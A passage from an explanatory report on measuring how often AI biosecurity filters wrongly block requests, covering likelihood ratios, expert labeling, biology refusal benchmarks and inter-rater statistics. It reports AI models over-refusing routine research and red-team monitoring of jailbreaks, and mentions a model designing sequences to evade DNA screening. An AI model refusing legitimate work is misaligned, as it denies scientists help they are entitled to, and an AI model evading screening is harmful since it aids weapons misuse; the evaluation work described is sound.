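The 69% also depends on the sign being as informative among blocked requests as among all requests, which may not be true. If the classifier reacts to requests for disguise, it will block many harmless users because they made such requests. If 20% of the harmless blocked requests contained the sign instead of 2%, there would be 180 of them alongside the 40 malicious ones, and the chance of malice would be only 18%. Reviewers should therefore measure a sign's likelihood ratio among blocked requests if they plan to use it there.

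### Signs with a shared cause

Multiplying the ratios for several suspicious signs works only if the signs are independent both among malicious users and among benign ones. The bird flu researcher used both a rented US server and a private email account with an auto-generated username. If each is 20 times as common among malicious users as among benign users, and the two are independent within each group, the combined ratio is 400 and the chance that a blocked request is malicious rises from 10% to 98%.

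But both signs could have the same innocent cause, which is that the researcher lives somewhere Claude isn't available. Somebody who hides their location will often hide their email address as well. The correct calculation is:

combined ratio = ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second sign among people who already show the first

If 90% of malicious users who hide their location also use such an email account, and 60% of harmless ones do, the account multiplies the odds of malice by only 1.5. The combined ratio is then 30, and the chance of malice is 77%. A reviewer who multiplied the original figures would therefore be far too confident.

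Even the 20 for hiding a location could be too high. In a country where Claude is unavailable, everyone who uses it has to get around the block, whatever their purpose. Once a reviewer knows that a user is in such a country, they can infer almost nothing about intent from the evasion. An AI and biosecurity expert who asked Gounder for anonymity said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European colleagues. Koblentz thought the evasion could be a sign of secrecy or just of scientists wanting the best tools.

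Repeated flags on one account add little evidence of bad intent when they share an innocent explanation, although OpenAI counts them when it decides whether to warn an organisation or cut off its access. A virologist may trigger the filter thirty times in a week because all of her work involves viruses, and those thirty flags are hardly stronger evidence than three. Reviewers would learn more from something her research wouldn't explain, such as a plan to release a virus.

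### Verified users as known-legitimate traffic

To estimate that 2% of harmless users show some sign, a company needs a group of users it already knows are harmless. Its verified access programme may provide one. Anthropic has a scheme for security teams, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* also invites life scientists to apply for advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and what they plan to do.

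The company can run its ordinary filter on these users' requests as a shadow deployment. Suppose verified virologists send 50,000 requests and the filter flags 20,000 of them. If nearly all of these users are honest, the filter would wrongly block about 40% of honest virologists' requests. The company can estimate this without guessing the intent behind each request. A filter could perform this badly on virology and still have the 0.09% false-positive rate in the invented dataset, because virologists send very little of the total traffic.

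These labels describe only the user's intent. A verified virologist may receive an answer that would be dangerous if someone else had it, so reviewers who define danger by uplift still have to read the answers.

Verified users are also an unusual group. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic limits its discounted plan for scientists to labs led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, though that plan doesn't unlock the blocked biology. If verification uses similar criteria, it will leave out many students, independent researchers and people at small companies, whose questions may be quite different. Verified users may also ask bolder questions because they expect an answer.

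This selection can distort the likelihood ratios. Scientists at well-known institutions in supported countries rarely need to disguise anything. Suppose that 2% of all harmless users show the sign, but only 0.5% of these scientists do. A reviewer who relied on the verified group would calculate a ratio of 80 instead of 20, and put the chance of malice at 90% instead of 69%. The reviewer would then be too quick to suspect honest people whom the programme left out.

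Stolen accounts can also lead to false labels. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had belonged to a verified customer, three weeks of criminal activity could have been labelled "legitimate". In 2025 Anthropic vetted users by hand before exempting them from its classifiers, checking their legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. It also hired outside firms to watch for markets in access keys leaked from exempt organisations. When a company discovers a theft, it should remove the labels from the affected period.

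Verifying who somebody is doesn't rule out that they will misuse their access once approved. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. A programme that accepted such rewards as proof of good faith could have approved this person.

A few malicious users matter much less when estimating a filter's error rate than when training a classifier. If 50 of the 50,000 requests from verified virologists were malicious, the estimate that the filter wrongly blocks 40% of honest requests would be off by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But an engineer who used the same data to train a classifier to recognise harmless requests would be giving it 50 requests that it should block, labelled as harmless.

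### When nationality or language stands in for intent

Intent is hard to observe, so reviewers may rely on more easily found facts, such as a user's country, language or job. Governments do this too. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* recounts that the US export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 were aimed at foreign nationals. Such a rule doesn't distinguish a Canadian cancer researcher from a foreign spy.

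A reviewer labeling requests has to estimate what a particular user intends, and nationality by itself is a poor guide. Even in the activity that Anthropic associated with adversarial state institutions, most of the research was ordinary civilian science. Weber proposes denying the strongest models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, but a government can have reasons for such export restrictions without believing that most people in those countries are dangerous.

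Using nationality or language as a shortcut can also hide the errors that it causes. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 blocked requests are in Chinese, and that 10% of them are malicious, the same share as in the other 700. Reviewers correctly identify those 30, but they also label 60 harmless ones as malicious because the language made them suspicious:

| Language | Blocked | Really malicious | Labeled malicious | Real false discovery rate | Reported false discovery rate |
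|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 300 | 30 | 90 | 90% | 70% |
| Other | 700 | 70 | 70 | 90% | 90% |

The filter now appears to make fewer mistakes with Chinese speakers, but only because the reviewers missed 60 of its mistakes. If engineers train the next classifier on these labels, it may learn to block more requests in Chinese, and reviewers with the same habit will mark those blocks as correct.

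Someone writing in a second language may describe an experiment vaguely because they don't know the English terms, and a reviewer may mistake the vagueness for concealment. The user's profession is more relevant to intent than their language, since a virologist has an obvious reason to ask about viruses. But a reviewer who trusts job titles too much will favour people with impressive ones over students and amateurs with equally good reasons to ask.

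To test whether a user's language, stated nationality or job affects reviewers' labels, a company can write several versions of the same request that differ only in these details. Each reviewer should see only one version, so that nobody notices the comparison. If reviewers call a question about viral evolution harmless when it comes from a professor in Boston and malicious when it comes from a professor in Tehran, the company knows that the country changed the label. It can then ask reviewers to judge requests with the country hidden, reveal it afterwards, and require a written reason for any label that changes.

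## Having experts label the requests

Experts judged 100 of the 1,000 blocked requests in the invented dataset to be dangerous, but a different group, or the same one working under different rules, could easily have arrived at 60 or 140. A company can make the result more trustworthy by fixing a procedure for settling labels, known as adjudication, before anyone reads a request:

1. Recruit reviewers with relevant expertise and vet them.
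2. Write a rubric that includes boundary cases.
3. Hide the filter's decision.
4. Fix how much context each reviewer sees.
5. Have two reviewers label every request independently.
6. Send disputes to a third reviewer or a panel.
7. Record each reviewer's confidence and reasons.
8. Slip in old requests now and then to check whether the standard has drifted.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

The choice of reviewers can affect the result. Virologists who have had their own questions blocked may find most blocks absurd, while people who have spent their careers in biodefence may see a threat in the same questions. A company should recruit from both groups and record each reviewer's background, so that it can check whether the groups label differently. It also has to vet the reviewers carefully, because the replayed answers to the 1,000 blocked requests might include about 100 dangerous ones,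 and the labels would show which ones they are.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that can browse the web and run programs, sorts sensitive biology answers into three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. High-risk dual use covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, growing or deploying a virus or other self-replicating agent, even if the work is for a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't enable laboratory work.

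Reviewers with only these definitions would still struggle to label the virologist's question about host adaptation if the model gave a general explanation with one practical detail. The rubric should include cases like hers, with the right label and the reason for it. A good way to find them is to have reviewers label 50 requests as a trial, then add the ones they disagree on to the rubric. The company should finish the rubric before it calculates any error rate, or it may be tempted to choose the wording that gives the better figure.

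Reviewers who know that the filter blocked a request may look for the reason, and in biology they can usually find one. AI models can behave similarly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents legitimate research tasks. GPT-5.5 itself declined about 4% of the tasks when asked to do them, but in one set-up it rejected 20% when asked to judge whether they raised a biosecurity concern. People may be less suggestible, and a company can find out by telling only half its reviewers about the block. If knowing about the block led reviewers to call 5% of the 900 harmless requests dangerous, the measured false discovery rate would fall from 90% to 85.5%.

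To hide the original decisions from reviewers, the company has to mix allowed requests in with the blocked ones. Otherwise, reviewers will soon work out that every request was blocked. The allowed requests should have scored just below the threshold, because reviewers could easily tell that an obviously harmless request had been allowed. Fallback notices and cut-off answers would also reveal the decision, so the company has to remove the notices and replace the cut-off answers with full replays.

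The danger in a request may be in an attached file. In one of Wintermute and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for help producing and purifying a protein described in an attached file. The wording is routine, but the protein is a toxin. A reviewer will probably call the request harmless unless they open the file and analyse the sequence. If reviewers decide for themselves how thoroughly to check, some of their disagreements will come from differences in effort. Every reviewer should get everything the filter received, along with the software needed to examine it.

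Comparing the labels of two reviewers who work separately can reveal a mistake made by one of them, but not a mistake made by both. If both trained in the same laboratory, they may both regard a risky technique as routine. The company can pair people from different backgrounds. It can also send the third reviewer a random sample of the requests on which the first two agreed, mixed in with those on which they disagreed.

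The rule for settling disputes also affects the result. Suppose the first two reviewers agree that 60 of the 1,000 blocked requests are dangerous and 860 are not, but disagree on the other 80. If the company counts every disputed request as dangerous, the false discovery rate is 86%. If it counts them all as harmless, the rate is 94%. If a panel divides them evenly, the rate is 90%. Panel members should write down their own labels before discussing the requests, because junior members may otherwise follow the most senior one.

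Recording probabilities helps here too, because a reviewer who is 55% sure and one who is 99% sure can give the same label. A written reason helps expose labels that are right by luck. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge a dangerous task, an agent got credit for rejecting it only if it also named a risk that a human reviewer had listed. A company could test its human reviewers in the same way. Letting reviewers choose a reason from a menu saves time, but people in a hurry will click the first one that fits.

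Reviewers' standards can also change over time. After several hundred harmless questions about proteins, a reviewer may stop reading closely, and a news story about biological weapons may make them suspicious again. If each batch of 200 requests includes 20 that the reviewers labeled months earlier, the company can see whether their labels have changed. It needs permission to keep those 20 past the usual deletion date. It must also remind reviewers to judge uplift by the tools available when the user sent the request. Otherwise, the standards of a reviewer who allows for newer tools will seem to have changed.

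### Virologists and threat analysts

A virologist can tell whether an answer is correct and would work in a laboratory, but a threat analyst, who studies how terrorists and governments acquire weapons, knows more about whether anyone would use it. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked a version of OpenAI's model without safeguards to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA manufacturers' screening. On most attempts the model found a method that worked against one commercial screening tool, but the method was already known and inconvenient in practice. A molecular biologist can confirm that the method works, but it takes someone who has studied attackers to judge whether they would put up with the inconvenience.

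Reviewers should answer these two questions separately. A virologist might call a request dangerous because the answer works, while an analyst calls it harmless because no attacker would bother with it. A third reviewer can't settle that disagreement by rereading the request. The company's definition of danger has to determine how the two answers combine.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did much of the analysts' work in advance. With outside specialists, it mapped the steps someone might take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and use it as a weapon. It called a step critical if failing at it would stop or greatly slow the attacker, the step was common to several types of attacker, and AI could play a central part in it. A virologist with such a map can check whether an answer helps with a critical step without guessing how a terrorist thinks. However, a map of known routes may leave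 out new ones.

Both kinds of expert may misjudge what a beginner could do with an answer, because a step that is obvious to them could stop a novice. To test what novices could do, OpenAI gave quizzes on producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin to people with scientific backgrounds outside biology. Their average anthrax score was 37.8% with ordinary resources such as search engines and 36.9% with ChatGPT agent. For abrin, the scores were 44.7% and 50.5%. The study was designed to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, if experts had labeled the same answers as major uplift for novices, these results would be a reason to doubt the labels.

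### How three biology benchmarks set their labels

Between May and July 2026, three teams published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for refusals in biology. Their task was easier than labeling real traffic because they could write the requests themselves and decide in advance which ones a model should refuse.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses public databases to label requests as benign, borderline or dual-use. It contains 47 sets of protein-design tasks, each with three versions that ask for similar work on different proteins. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses one from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version uses a protein that the database marks as a toxin, or one from an organism that requires maximum containment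 or that the US government regulates as a "select agent".

For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, each of which had to pass three rounds of review and be approved by consensus. The top tier, "catastrophe avoidance", has 249 prompts that models should refuse for almost everyone. Another 149 cover dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. Models should always answer the remaining 144, which are safe even though many deal with alarming subjects.

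Wintermute and colleagues had 14 specialists write 107 tasks. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research and invented the other 46, called "Red-Team" tasks, most of which have a hazard hidden in an attached file.

| | RefusalBench | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 141 prompts | 542 prompts | 107 tasks |
| Who set the labels | Database rules | 15 experts, by consensus | 14 experts, with internal peer review |
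| Systems tested | 19 models | 52 models | 16 pairings of a model with agent software |
| Refusals of dangerous or dual-use items | 0% to 100% | 5.6% to 96.4% | 1% to 62% |
| Refusals of harmless or routine items | 0% to 91.5% | About 0% to 24% | 7% to 74% |

Marshall and colleagues report about 96% agreement, and Weidener and colleagues report an average of 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both figures are for AI judges deciding whether a model had refused, not for experts deciding whether a request was dangerous. BioTIER's consensus rule removes any prompt on which the experts couldn't agree. A company can't remove such requests from its log, so its experts will probably disagree more often.

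Two of the benchmarks would label similar requests differently. Wintermute and colleagues classify designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin as Routine, because it resembles antivenom research. Weidener and colleagues put designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin in their dual-use tier. A rule based only on the target wouldn't distinguish a request for a poison from a request for its antidote. An expert would see the difference immediately. But Wintermute and colleagues caution that their Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably set different thresholds.

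Nearly every system Wintermute and colleagues tested refused more Routine tasks than hidden hazards. Systems that refused more of one also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), probably because the filters reacted to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology.

Marshall and colleagues found that the models that refused the largest share of dangerous prompts also refused the largest share of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and 24% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were concentrated in topics close to the boundary between the two, where the experts' labels are presumably least certain. Most models also answered every prompt in one of the high-risk themes. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, but the developers may have drawn the line in a different place from the experts.

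A fixed set of labels helps researchers notice when a filter changes. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same. The prompts, labels and grading were identical in both tests, so the safeguards on the other three models had almost certainly changed.

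### Why a raw refusal rate misranks models

A model that refused every question would come first in a ranking by refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues argue that such rankings are misleading and that a better measure is Youden's J:

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. For their main results, Weidener and colleagues treat the dual-use prompts as dangerous and the benign ones as harmless. For these four models, the two measures give exactly opposite rankings:

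| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than Opus 4.5, but all of the increase came from benign and borderline prompts, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use one. Someone who looked only at the overall refusal rate might have mistaken this for a safety improvement.

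The argument against raw refusal rates is sound, but *J* depends on which requests are labeled dangerous. The dual-use prompts count as dangerous even though they describe legitimate research, so a model gets credit for refusing a scientist who may have a good reason to ask. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly aim at harm and have no medical or defensive purpose. If these are counted as the dangerous requests instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth place to second and its *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92, because it refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts but only 17% of the dual-use ones. Its ranking therefore depends on whether a model should refuse people like the virologist. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge which borderline refusals were warranted.

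*J* also does not depend on how rare dangerous requests are. The filter in the invented dataset has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.09%, so its *J* is 0.83. That is higher than Grok 4.20's, even though nine in ten of the filter's blocks are wrong.

### Expert labels at OpenAI

When OpenAI (2025) released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it added a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from red-teamers, people who try to get around a model's safeguards. The red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe in about 1,000 hours of work. OpenAI simulated the monitor's decisions on these and found that it missed 4, a recall of 98.7%. A monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%, and OpenAI didn't report how often its monitor blocked harmless conversations.

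A red-teamer's flag is also more of a first label than a final one. Three months later, 16 red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tested ChatGPT agent. They submitted 179 sets of conversations and considered 110 of them unsafe. Only 16 of the 179 scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after a manual review that the content was allowed. If the 309 conversations from April were similar, many of them may not have met OpenAI's own standard for danger.

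For ChatGPT agent's monitor, OpenAI built a test set that biology experts labeled by hand and "cross calibrated". The monitor's recall on this set was 84% and its precision was 65%, so the experts considered about a third of the examples it flagged acceptable. OpenAI had filled the set with difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and answers on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The lower recall therefore doesn't mean that monitoring had become worse since April, and the precision figure can't be applied to ordinary traffic. Because the set includes acceptable answers, it can also show how often the monitor wrongly flags them, which the April test could not. OpenAI did not publish the size of the set or how often the experts agreed, though it acknowledges that its policy may conflict with expert opinion because experts don't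 fully agree about dual-use technology.

OpenAI also sent two days of the red-teamers' traffic to its enforcement staff, who reviewed and banned the account of every red-teamer active in that period. The bans were correct by the content definition but mistaken by the intent definition, because the users were helping OpenAI test its safeguards.

Experts can't label everything, and OpenAI sometimes uses automatic labels instead. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it automatically labeled simulated ChatGPT conversations to predict rates of forbidden content such as harassment. The company warns that these labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. Help with biological weapons is very rare, so experts would still need to check automatic labels for it.

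### Cost, secrecy and conflicts of interest

If two experts spend 15 minutes each on 1,000 requests, the work takes 500 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $75,000, not including the time to resolve disagreements. A company could have junior biologists clear the 600 requests that look benign first, which would cut the experts' time to 200 hours. But a request with a toxin hidden in a file would look benign too, so the experts should recheck some of the cleared requests.

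Reviewers with a security clearance may know which techniques a foreign weapons programme is pursuing, and that knowledge could change a label. But they may not be allowed to write down the reason, so a colleague without clearance would have to trust the label. Governments mostly clear their own citizens, so a panel that required clearance would exclude most of the world's virologists and might have nobody who could read the 300 Chinese-language requests properly.

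The work can be hard on reviewers, who may spend their days reading about mass killing without being free to discuss it at home. Shorter shifts and counselling help with this. Reviewers may also fear blame if they clear a request and an attack follows, whereas nobody is likely to blame them for agreeing with a mistaken block. This fear pushes them towards labelling requests "dangerous". To reduce it, a company can keep measurement separate from enforcement, so that a reviewer's label never unblocks a request or bans a user.

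A developer that labels its own blocks has an interest in the result, because every block its staff label dangerous is one fewer published mistake. In the earlier example, the false discovery rate could be between 86% and 94% depending on how the labelers classify the 80 disputed requests, and staff who built the filter may sincerely judge most of those requests dangerous.

Outside experts can help label requests, but the field is small and some of them have ties to AI companies. Specialists from SecureBio advised OpenAI on its biological threat model, and SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. SecureBio staff also led the work on BioTIER, which several AI companies helped fund, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in writing the prompts or analysing the results. Other experts may have an interest in seeing fewer requests blocked. Weidener and colleagues,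 who all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, describe flat refusals of tasks that their field considers routine. A company that wants credible labels could hire reviewers from both groups, pay them the same whatever they conclude, and publish how often they disagreed with its own staff.

Readers can't easily check the labels because the most dangerous requests have to stay secret. Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of their 15 openly harmful prompts, Marshall and colleagues require readers to apply for access, and Wintermute and colleagues have released only two of their 107 tasks. A company's blocked requests also contain users' private information, so the most practical way to check their labels is probably to let a second group of vetted outsiders relabel a random sample without seeing the first group's answers.

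## Handling disagreement between labelers

If a second group of experts relabels some of the 1,000 blocked requests, a few of their labels will differ from the first group's. The company should find out why the labels differ before it decides whose to use, because the remedy depends on the cause.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) describes three sources of disagreement about safety: people misunderstand or misapply the task, the rules are ambiguous, or people hold different values. Reviewers of blocked requests often also disagree because they haven't seen the same information.

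| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A reviewer overlooks a toxin in an attached file | Training and spot checks |
| Missing context | Only one reviewer has read the account's history | Give everyone the same records |
| Unclear rubric | The rules don't cover a general explanation with one practical detail | Rewrite the rule |
| Different values or risk tolerance | Two reviewers agree that an answer has a tiny chance of helping an attacker, but only one finds that acceptable | Decide whose standard applies, and report the split |

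More training mainly fixes disagreements caused by mistakes. It can also help with an unclear rubric if the trainers tell everyone how to read it, but that reading is a new rule and they should write it down. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) gave each of its 3,489 test prompts its own rubric, listing possible harms and exceptions such as legal information. This raised one AI judge's agreement with people from 87% to 95%. A company can't write a rubric for every blocked request, but it could write one for each kind that keeps causing disputes.

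Training can also hide differences in values, because reviewers learn which label the company expects. Agreement would then rise even if nobody had changed their mind about how much risk is too much.

In practice, the causes of disagreement are hard to tell apart. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the US judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in 350 conversations. Oesterling and colleagues later fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people had mistakenly marked a safe response as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't make clear whether that was good enough. Clarifying the instructions would require deciding how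 firmly a chatbot ought to respond, which is a question of values.

Asking reviewers for their reasons is simpler, though Oesterling and colleagues cite research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The old requests that a company slips in to check for drift can also help, because a reviewer who contradicts their own earlier label was probably careless or unsure. If two reviewers with the same records and the same clear rule both stick to their labels, they probably differ in values.

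### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of requests to which two reviewers give the same label. In an earlier example, two reviewers agreed that 60 of the 1,000 blocked requests were dangerous and 860 were not, and disagreed on the other 80. Their agreement was therefore 92%. But reviewers who picked labels at random would also agree most of the time, as long as both rarely chose "dangerous". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

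kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose the 80 disputes split evenly, so that each reviewer called 100 requests dangerous. If they had chosen those 100 at random, both would have said "dangerous" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of requests and "not dangerous" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and

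kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

The result depends heavily on how rare danger is. In each row of this table, the reviewers disagree on 80 requests out of 1,000:

| Both say dangerous | Both say not dangerous | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 460 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 60 | 860 | 92% | 82% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 910 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| 0 | 920 | 92% | 92.3% | −0.04 |

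Kappa can be close to zero even when reviewers agree on nearly everything, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. The low figure is still a useful warning, because when one reviewer in the third row calls a request dangerous, the other agrees only 20% of the time, compared with 92% in the top row. But it doesn't show that the reviewers in the third row are less skilled, since the same two people would usually get a lower kappa on ordinary traffic than on a test set that is half dangerous.

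In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether 1,050 responses from AI models complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6%, but their kappa was only 0.66. One person marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both marked 93 of the same responses, and that the first person alone marked 68 of the 78 they disagreed on. Careless mistakes would probably have split more evenly, so the two people were most likely applying different thresholds.

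Mishra and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.85. With two possible labels, PABAK is twice the proportion of requests on which reviewers agree, minus one. It would be 0.84 in every row of the table above, so it can't show whether reviewers agree about the rare dangerous requests. A company should publish how many requests both reviewers called dangerous, how many neither did, and how many each flagged alone. Readers can calculate all of these measures from those four counts.

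### How often people disagree

People disagree even about whether a model has refused. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers labeled 50 responses using written guidelines. Each pair agreed on 82% to 90% of the responses, with a kappa between 0.63 and 0.79. Their disagreements included two responses in which a model didn't provide what the user requested, which was Sherlock Holmes's medical records in one case and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland in the other. Under the guidelines, telling a user that a request is impossible doesn't count as a refusal, but it isn't always obvious whether a model is doing that or declining.

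Partial refusals are harder to label consistently. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, had two graduate students sort 500 responses into refusals, partial refusals and full answers. The students agreed on 95.8% overall but on only 48.57% of the partial refusals. The overall figure was high mostly because 86% of the responses were plain refusals. The same students also judged whether attempts to make a model write harmful text had succeeded. They agreed on 87% of cases, but with a kappa of just 0.31. Most attempts were labeled successful, so high agreement was likely even by chance. Many of the disagreements were over cases where the model complied but produced milder text, and a clearer rubric might have settled them.

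Whether a request is harmful is usually harder to judge. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) chose prompts that a classifier had scored near the middle of its range. People who labeled the same prompts had a kappa of 0.55. The new labels differed from the original ones for 27.5% of prompts. Because 15.2% of prompts went from safe to harmful and 12.3% went from harmful to safe, the share labeled harmful rose by only about 3 percentage points. Two groups of reviewers could likewise report almost the same error rate for a filter while disagreeing about hundreds of individual blocks.

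These labels took a median of 57 seconds each, and the labelers saw only the prompt. Experts with more time and the full conversation might agree more often. But blocked requests that score just above a filter's threshold are probably about as ambiguous as these prompts.

Relevant experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harm to disabled people, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Its four labelers had personal experience of disability. Two of them judged each of 525 model responses, and they disagreed on 143 (27.2%), with an average kappa of 0.31. They agreed relatively well about physical harm but hardly at all about pity, where kappa was 0.09.

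The same four people agreed more about the prompts themselves, scoring 0.63 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, but their typical ratings still ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale of harm. They seem to have agreed about which harms were worse but not about how bad something had to be to get a high rating. Biosecurity experts could easily differ in the same way, and more training in virology wouldn't resolve the difference.

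Earlier datasets had similar problems. *ToxicChat* (2023) reports 96.11% agreement on real conversations with a chatbot, of which 7.22% were toxic. Two people who flagged that share at random would agree about 87% of the time. For *WildGuard* (2024), a widely used set of safety labels, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across three labeling tasks.

DICES was designed to study differences between groups of people. On one measure of agreement, Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other racial and ethnic groups did. On two other measures, White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. Oesterling and colleagues also found differences by age and education. Millennials were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot kindly changed the subject after a flat-earth claim. College-educated raters objected when the chatbot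 suggested tea for a cough, while less educated raters considered that safe. These patterns come from a small set of provocative conversations, and Oesterling and colleagues caution against using them to predict what any individual will think.

The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of the conversations, and in most of those the expert called the conversation unsafe while the crowd called it safe. A company that replaced its experts with a cheaper crowd could therefore get a very different error rate, even if both groups labeled carefully.

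Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters whose work looked poor, for instance because they had rushed or given every conversation the same label. A company should be careful about removing reviewers for giving identical labels, because someone reviewing allowed requests might correctly label them all harmless. Planting a few requests that are known to be dangerous would show whether the reviewer was paying attention.

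### Rules for combining votes

Suppose that three reviewers label each of the 1,000 blocked requests. All three call 40 requests dangerous, two of them call another 60 dangerous, one calls 150 dangerous, and nobody objects to the remaining 750. The company still needs a rule for turning these votes into labels:

| A request is dangerous if | Dangerous | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three say so (unanimity) | 40 | 96% |
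| At least two say so (majority) | 100 | 90% |
| At least one says so (any vote) | 250 | 75% |

If one vote out of three is enough to label a request dangerous, every reviewer's false alarms count. When each reviewer independently mislabels 5% of harmless requests, about 14% of harmless requests will be labelled dangerous. Requiring a unanimous vote misses more of the dangerous requests. If each reviewer independently recognises 80% of them, all three will recognise only 51%, while at least two will recognise 90%. Majority voting is therefore a sensible default when most disagreements are mistakes.

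Majority voting works less well when reviewers have different values, because the result depends on which group has the most seats. The labels from a panel of two virologists and one threat analyst will mostly reflect the virologists' views, and replacing one virologist with another analyst could change many of them. In the DICES dataset, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had called safe. A company could use different rules for different purposes, such as investigating an allowed request if a single reviewer labels it dangerous, even if it uses majority labels for its published error rate.

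Discussion can clear up mistakes and missing context. If one reviewer points out that an attached file contains a toxin, the others will probably change their labels at once. But if the dispute is about how much risk to accept, the most persistent reviewer may win. Reviewers who change their labels should record which fact persuaded them. If nobody can name one, the reviewers probably still differ in their values, even though their labels now match.

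Another option is to let one more person settle the disputes. In the disability study, a fifth rater judged the 143 disputed responses and called 57 of them harmful, bringing the overall harmful share to 23.6%. That share would have been about 13% if Kim and colleagues had counted only the responses that both original labelers called harmful, and 40% if they had counted every response that either labeler did. One person's judgment therefore determined where the result fell within that wide range.

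### The Dawid and Skene model

Counting votes gives every reviewer equal weight, although some are more reliable than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. It begins with a rough guess at how likely each request is to be dangerous, such as the share of reviewers who said so. It then alternates between two steps:

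1. Assume that the current probabilities are right, and use them to estimate how common dangerous requests are, how often each reviewer recognises one, and how often each reviewer wrongly flags a harmless one.
2. Assume that those estimates are right, and use them to recalculate the probability that each request is dangerous.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

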